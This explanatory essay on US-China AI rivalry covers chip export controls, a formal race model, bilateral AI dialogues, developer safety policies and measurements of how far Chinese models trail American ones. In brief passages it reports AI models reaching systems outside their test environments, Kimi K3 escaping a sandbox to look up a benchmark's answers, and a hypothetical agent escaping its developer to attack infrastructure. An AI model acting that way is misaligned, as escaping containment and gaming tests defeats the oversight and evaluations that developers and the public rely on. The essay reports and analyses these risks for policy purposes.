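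If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices use AI well, and a government that withholds models from its own businesses slows their adoption of AI. Ding's theory gives much less support to chip sales. It concerns adoption at home, and it implies that Americans should worry about Chinese businesses adopting AI quickly, which Nvidia's chips would help them do. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. But *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that favors stricter controls, states that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China. Someone who accepts Ding's theory can therefore still oppose selling chips.

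The theory would also matter less if AI soon starts to improve itself quickly, because the process it describes takes decades and the contest might then end in three years. According to Rhodium Group, Huang's camp sees self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development. Mueller goes further and argues that there is no race at all, because there is no finish line.

### The factual claims behind the two arguments

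The arguments rest on different claims about the world:

- For chips, the United States must be able to use China's dependence as leverage.
- For chips, bans must also speed up China's development of substitutes by enough to outweigh the computing power they deny it.
- For models, customers who leave after losing access must mostly stay away.

A country can gain leverage when others depend on its exports. China's threat to withhold rare earths helped persuade the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule in 2025. Selling chips gives a country less leverage, because chips keep working for years after shipments stop, while manufacturers use up rare earths and need more. Washington could threaten to withhold only the next generation of chips, and doing so would start the search for substitutes that Huang warns about. Renting out chips would give Washington more leverage, because a cloud company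 can cut off a customer immediately.

Amodei rejects this idea, writing in January 2026 that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" because they are determined to build their own industry either way (AsiaOne). Huang has also undercut it by saying in May 2026 that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). The tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China suggests that he was wrong, but if he were right, the United States would have little dependence left to exploit.

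As for substitution, China was subsidizing its chip industry long before the American controls. The $47 billion state fund from 2024 that Mueller cites was the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014. The government didn't relax when American sales were renewed, either. In the same week that Trump approved sales of the H200, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in new support for chipmakers. The controls probably added urgency, since they gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to do what their government already wanted, but it is hard to tell how much.

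Rhodium Group has estimates that show how large the effect would need to be. It compared a policy of letting Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud providers with one of strict controls on chips and renting. For each, it estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| | **China's chip production grows slowly** | **China's chip production grows quickly** |
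|---|---|---|
| **Renting through American cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict controls** | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is entirely right, strict controls cause the fast growth and continued access prevents it. The choice is then between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the American advantage is about five times in both. Strict controls would also give the United States a larger advantage in 2027, at 12 times rather than 7. So on these estimates, strict controls would leave the United States worse off in 2030 only if substitution had a bigger effect than the whole difference between slow and fast growth. The estimates don't cover Huang's worries about later years or about Huawei's sales in other countries, and renting is not quite the policy he proposes, but they make his argument look hard to sustain over the period that Amodei considers decisive.

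The claim about lost customers is hard to judge from first principles. Switching between models usually takes far less work than switching between chips, so customers can easily leave an American developer and later return. They are more likely to stay away if they have bought their own hardware, adapted an open-weight model to their needs, or, like South Korea, started a national program to develop models. Customers who leave Anthropic may also move to another American developer. Gordon reported that, after the June order, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses.

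## The case that racing is the greater danger

Amodei and Huang both want the United States to keep its lead in AI, but they disagree about how. Some scholars of international relations and AI safety think the rivalry itself could end in disaster for both countries, whichever is ahead. They think a government weighing chip controls or release limits should first consider how these measures affect the chance of war or of losing control of AI, and then how they affect the gap between the two countries.

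*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The country that pushes for a race could lose it. Either country could go to war to stop the other from winning. And developers in a hurry could build a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that people can no longer shut down. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

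The race could lead to war because a state that expects the winner to dominate the loser might attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this would happen: politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, both countries have nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Bauschard makes a related point about American strategy: an overwhelming US lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

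### A model of racing teams

The argument about losing control assumes that competition makes developers less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out when this would happen in a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and four quantities determine the outcome:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Ability (c).** Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, ability mostly decides who wins. If it is small, cutting corners does.
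- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety.
- **Hostility (e).** At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

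In a race between two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1, suppose neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. It then wins without a disaster 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54 percent, of the time, so it is better off. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep lowering their safety until they reach 0.5. If one team then went down to 0.4, the race's value to it would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24, so neither goes lower. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster.

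If hostility is only 0.5, the first cut would lower a team's value from 0.75 to about 0.74, so neither team makes it. In general, teams without information choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| | **No team knows any ability** | **Each knows its own** | **All know everyone's** |
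|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, hostility 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, hostility 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, hostility 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **Five teams, hostility 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, but when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams lowers the risk by making a weak, reckless winner less likely. Surprisingly, knowing more about ability also raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. If μ were 2, two teams with no information about ability would choose complete safety even at full hostility.

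When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. At full hostility, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. This supports part of Amodei's case for chip controls, since a longer lead increases safety. But if the controls lengthened the lead by half and raised hostility by half, the leader would be no safer than before.

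Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a "healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and would then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing unacceptable damage to the United States. The plan also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead this way. The leader in the model does so because it understands the danger exactly, but a real government may well not.

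### Where the model fits two states badly

The United States has several competing AI companies rather than one team, and their managers make most of the decisions about safety. Even complete trust between the US and Chinese governments would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with reasons to hurry. The model also draws each team's ability independently from the same range, but the United States has far more chips, and Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation.

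In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, teams race to a single finish line and choose their level of safety only once. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can become more careful after a small accident. The model is therefore too pessimistic if warnings come before a disaster, and the paper acknowledges that a more realistic version could let teams adjust over time.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a careless developer in second place could cause one too. The model also caps hostility at 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might have that preference, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that someone starts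 a war.

### What happens if one side holds back

Critics usually reply that unilateral restraint would only give China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that with a moratorium or heavy regulation "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Armstrong and colleagues don't analyze this case, but the fully hostile pair from the example above can illustrate it. Suppose one team commits to complete safety while its rival stays at a safety level of 0.5. The careful team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eight, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

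But the rival can now win often without taking such large risks, so its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to 12 percent. The careful team wins a third of all races, always safely, whereas before it won half of all races but only a quarter of all races safely. So even a team that doesn't care about its rival can gain from holding back, if the rival notices and takes fewer risks. The example is stylized, but it suggests that the reply is right about the lead and could still be wrong about the policy. Much depends on China's response, which those who make the reply mostly assume.

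*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the US and China could hold back together. It starts from what supporters of a race believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also overpower its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people who directed it would have more power than a democracy could check.

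They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back means little unless breaking it is punished. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, so reliable evidence that the other is holding back could be enough to stop it from racing. In the race model, fully hostile teams face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains from cutting some safety whatever its rival chooses. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hostile the two governments are.

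That evidence is hard to get. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies most likely to build such a system sell their best models to ordinary businesses. Inspectors might also discover how close each side is to the other, and in the race model that kind of knowledge raises the risk. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than large data centers.

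### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race, as well as the race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggested describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration. In a later passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who profit from it. He thinks the real race is among American companies.

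If American officials believe that China is racing, they restrict its access to chips and relax rules for their own companies. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back and put more effort into AI, which seems to confirm the Americans' belief.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives evidence for the first part of this argument. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, is about using AI across industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously. The article reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government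 money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's main funder is closely linked to Anthropic, which the article also criticizes.

This is good evidence that some Americans have exaggerated China's plans, but it doesn't show that China isn't competing. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The article points out that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, but neither has Washington. The article itself dates American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Rendall and colleagues make the more careful claim that China does not clearly appear to be racing but might start if it thought the United States was. They also take the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either.

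There is less evidence that rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai told Samm Sacks, an American China specialist, that the US AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The plan's first line declared a race for global dominance. This is one person's account, and Chinese officials had their own reasons to invest in AI long before the plan appeared.

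### Beijing's answer to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked American developers to slow down and Washington to tighten controls on China. The reaction showed how such proposals can be received in Beijing. China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof of American designs and, as Stan observed, treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy.

The state-run Global Times then published objections from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but openly tries to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI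 company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

A state newspaper chose these comments, so they may not represent what Chinese researchers think in general. Xiang's objection is still serious, because the chip controls Amodei needs to make an American slowdown safe also give Chinese officials a reason to distrust the slowdown. Liu's comment is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that the language of a race changes how governments treat companies.

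### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). They don't seem to have discussed AI at length. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress on the main disputes, and the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up.

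Their Washington summit in September produced somewhat more. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. (Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", not only the kind that Rendall and colleagues fear.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

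A channel like this could help if, say, an AI agent that had escaped its American developer attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook the attack for a military operation. The channel would do little to stop a developer from cutting corners beforehand. The White House also immediately set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

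Trump rejected broader cooperation with China on AI. After the summit, he said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On September 29, he said that working with Xi to govern AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. After meeting American AI executives later that day, he again rejected both a slowdown and safety cooperation with China (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026). Instead, he announced a voluntary safety accord with six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

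Trump's reason is a good one for keeping the methods behind the best models secret, but a weaker one for refusing to share safety research. If China might still build superintelligence first, Americans would want Chinese developers to know how to control it, which is why Rendall and colleagues recommend joint safety research even if arms control fails. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so sharing it could shrink the US lead.

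Others who favor talks expect little from them without pressure. Before the September summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue alongside the strictest possible export controls. The administration has kept the dialogue narrow, but it has also licensed H200 sales and suspended the Affiliates Rule, so it has not really tried his approach.

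In November the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement responds to one of the fears about war, that a country falling behind might let software decide when to launch nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how the commitment would work. It would also be hard for either country to check that the other was keeping it, because an officer who approves every computer recommendation within seconds looks, from outside, much like one who makes the decision.

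## How state rivalry has changed what developers do

The race model in the previous section predicts that competition makes developers less careful, but it doesn't distinguish a race between countries from one between companies. OpenAI would want to release models before Anthropic and Google even if China had no AI industry. A decision can be traced to rivalry between states only if a government ordered, paid for or obstructed something, or if a company acted specifically because of a foreign competitor, and tense relations at the time are not enough.

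### China in American AI policy

American politicians invoke China for different purposes. Within days of DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launched in 1957 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Schumer wanted both parties to do more for American AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson has cited China to argue against heavy regulation, which he thinks would lose the race.

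By July 2026, officials in Washington faced three open questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get other countries to use American AI (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). People who want the US to beat China could disagree about any of them.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models before their release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" among the order's aims, alongside better cybersecurity. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Trump postponed a signing planned for late May after objections from the industry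 and from David Sacks, and the final order allows 30 days, according to PPC Land.

This doesn't prove that fear of China shortened the review, since a three-month wait delays revenue whoever the competitors are. But if every American developer had to wait equally long, only foreign developers would gain an advantage. The argument about China is therefore more relevant to rules for the whole industry than to one company's decision to be careful. It is also convenient for companies, because policymakers in Washington are more persuaded by a threat to the country's lead than by a company's lost revenue.

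### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The largest American developers publish policies on how they will handle severe risks, and two of these policies let the developer do less about those risks if its competitors do less.

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it added a clause for the case in which another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", as OpenAI put it. In that case, "we may adjust our requirements". The company promised to meet four conditions first:

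- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions should prevent OpenAI from quietly copying a careless rival, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The third condition, which concerns overall risk, is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model that anyone can use, a second one adds less risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet the more reckless the rival has been.

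The clause applies to Google as much as to DeepSeek, and competition from several American companies gave OpenAI reason enough to write it. Its appearance three months after DeepSeek R1 is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI had China in mind.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause the development and deployment of a model if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

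Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It has also made commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own promises on AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its critical development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. These measures are substantial, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to make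 that argument.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and reckless competitors don't, had "not yet arisen". In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but customers and governments can't rely on this as they could on a commitment.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The policy's explanation of the change refers to other AI developers without singling out Chinese ones, so commercial competition was probably the main cause. State rivalry may have contributed indirectly, because politicians who cite China help to prevent the regulation that Anthropic said was lacking. How much it contributed depends on whether Congress would have regulated AI if China were far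 behind, and Congress had many other reasons not to.

Rivalry between states also gives developers a reason to guard more carefully against theft. A company worried only about commercial competitors would not need to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's recommendations reflect this. They would base security on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

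Strong competition also did not stop OpenAI from adding safeguards in August 2026, a month after the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. These concerns evidently mattered more to OpenAI that month than the new Chinese competitor. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent in computing overhead, and began to rewrite the framework.

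### What the White House accord asks for

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

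1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
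4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements now. Trump called it morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no penalty for a company that breaks the accord, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

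Recent accidents shaped the content more than rivalry with China did. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, which explains the wording about unintended hacking. Zuckerberg said the purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, which companies also want for commercial reasons.

Rivalry with China is easier to see in what the accord leaves out. Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day. None of the accord's four layers sets a level of danger at which a company has to delay a model, so a developer can comply fully and still release models as fast as it can.

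An agreement that covers the leading American developers is a step toward what Anthropic's policy calls for, because a company that pays for audits falls behind less if its competitors pay for them too. But Anthropic's conditional commitments require confidence that others are acting, and private reports from evaluators that each company picks won't provide much of it.

### Why Chinese developers build cheap, open models

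Chinese developers compete with American ones to build the most capable model, but they also compete in other areas, mainly efficiency, price, openness and use in industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this broader competition to both constraints on the industry and the Chinese government's priorities. State rivalry explains competition in some of these areas better than in others.

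State rivalry explains the push for efficiency better than it explains other changes in what developers do. American export controls and Chinese import limits both make chips scarce for Chinese developers, which gives them a strong reason to get more out of each one. Chow says they are turning to better algorithms and to "fast following", which means letting others discover what works and then quickly reproducing it. A fast follower saves the computing power that the leader used on failed experiments.

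Moonshot AI saved compute in two ways with its Kimi K3 models. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose network has many specialized parts but uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs far less compute to run than its 2.8 trillion parameters suggest. Moonshot also built the next version, K3.1 Pro, from K3 instead of starting from scratch. It added much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts at a task, across hundreds of types of work, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. American developers use both methods too, because a model that is cheaper to run earns more. Chinese companies would have pursued efficiency anyway, but scarcity has made them pursue it harder.

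Chinese developers' low prices have more to do with competition inside China than with rivalry with the United States. Lin (2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*) calls this domestic competition brutal and observes that discussions in Washington dwell on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax compete for the same customers, and they would undercut one another even if relations with the United States were excellent.

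Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, gives the government a larger role. He argues that Beijing seeks influence by getting Chinese AI widely used, so it favors models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. Open models bring in less revenue, so they are viable only if they cost little to build. He says the government helps lower that cost, starting with central control over where data centers go, which the current five-year plan lays out.

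Companies also have their own reasons to publish weights, and the license for Kimi K3 shows some of them. Anyone may use, modify and distribute the model. But certain businesses that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a set level of users or revenue must display its branding, according to TechInformed. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt. These terms look like those of a start-up that wants free publicity from small users and a share of the income from large ones. A developer interested only in spreading Chinese technology would have little need for them.

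State rivalry gives Chinese start-ups more reason to publish their models' weights, because doing so eases both their shortage of chips and foreign customers' distrust of Chinese companies. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, has kept some of its largest models closed. This suggests that companies publish weights when it suits their business, and that the government has so far been willing to let them choose.

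The use of AI in industry is the clearest case of government direction, since it is the purpose of China's AI+ Initiative. China would probably want AI in its factories whatever the United States did, so this is better evidence of the effect of state policy than of state rivalry.

### Moonshot's decision to limit hacking ability

Rivalry does not always make developers less careful. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it deliberately gave up some of the model's ability, even though it was short of chips and competing with DeepSeek at home and richer companies abroad.

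Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed this to security material in some of the general training data and to reinforcement learning tasks about security. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

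It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's results for two other open models:

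| **Model** | **Tasks solved** |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They also seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm, since by its own figures the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test.

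Outside testing confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it against simulated company networks with no human defenders, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. On one small network, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5, one of the models that the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw in June, succeeded in two of ten, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

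K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's hacking tasks. Refusals would have offered limited protection, because people who download a model can train them away. Removing knowledge from a model before release is one of the few lasting precautions, though a determined user could restore some of it with further training. The developer of a closed model can also restrict how people use it after release. According to Martin, Anthropic announced in December 2026 that it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, after reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

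Pressure from foreign governments may also be part of why Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Michael Kratsios had accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. In August K3 drew more scrutiny by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore has good reason to show that it is responsible, particularly if it fears Washington will restrict its models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision to wider alarm about AI-powered attacks, which companies and governments in both countries share.

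Moonshot itself explained that publishing the weights should not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It claimed that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that defenders benefit from open models too. The released version also scored just below DeepSeek's open model, while the untrimmed one would have scored above it. Like OpenAI's clause, this standard depends on what competitors have done. As closed models become better at hacking, Moonshot can publish more dangerous models without breaking its rule.

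## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ, sometimes even for the same model, mainly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For the second half of 2026, results on mostly public tests put the lag at roughly two to five months. The lag is probably longer on tests that developers can't prepare for.

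### How to count the months

To measure the lag in months, analysts find the first American model that scored at least as high as the best Chinese model and count the time between their releases.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, shows how much room this leaves for judgment. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). K3 scored 157.3, which falls between the scores of two record-setting American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2 in early February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6 in early March). K3's lag is 4.4 months if counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to pass its score, or 5.3 months if counted from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-holder it beat.

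The scores are also uncertain. Their 90 percent ranges overlap (154.7 to 159.7 for K3 and 156.1 to 161.2 for GPT-5.4 Pro), so an analyst could reasonably call the two models equal. K3's lag would then be only 2.8 months, counted from late April, when GPT-5.5 Pro overtook both.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) preferred to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the gap between the lines, which was 6.1 months in July. Trend lines smooth out the jumps between releases, but they are slow to show that a country has sped up.

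All of these methods measure past lags. The more important question for policy is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the level that American models have now, but answering it requires a forecast. This future lag equals the past one only if both countries advance at the same speed.

### One model, four answers

The choice of tests can matter even more than the rule for counting. DeepSeek published its own results when it released V4 Pro in April 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) then tested the model for the US Commerce Department. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The ECI also covers V4 Pro, and the last row of the table measures the lag from the first American model to score as high on that index.

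| **Source of the scores** | **American model at the same level** | **V4 Pro's lag** |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, from yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, from Epoch AI | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI uses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its reported scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent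 of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

Three of the nine tests account for most of this difference. V4 Pro scored 32 percent on hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 scored 71. V4 Pro scored 44 against 78 on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in other languages, and 46 against 79 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests it came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, partly because both models were near the maximum in mathematics. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so these three tests carried roughly half the weight.

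Critics noticed that CAISI built two of the three tests itself, the hacking set and PortBench. An uncharitable reader could object that the US government found American models best on tests that only it can run. CAISI's department also runs the export controls, so it has an interest in the result. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

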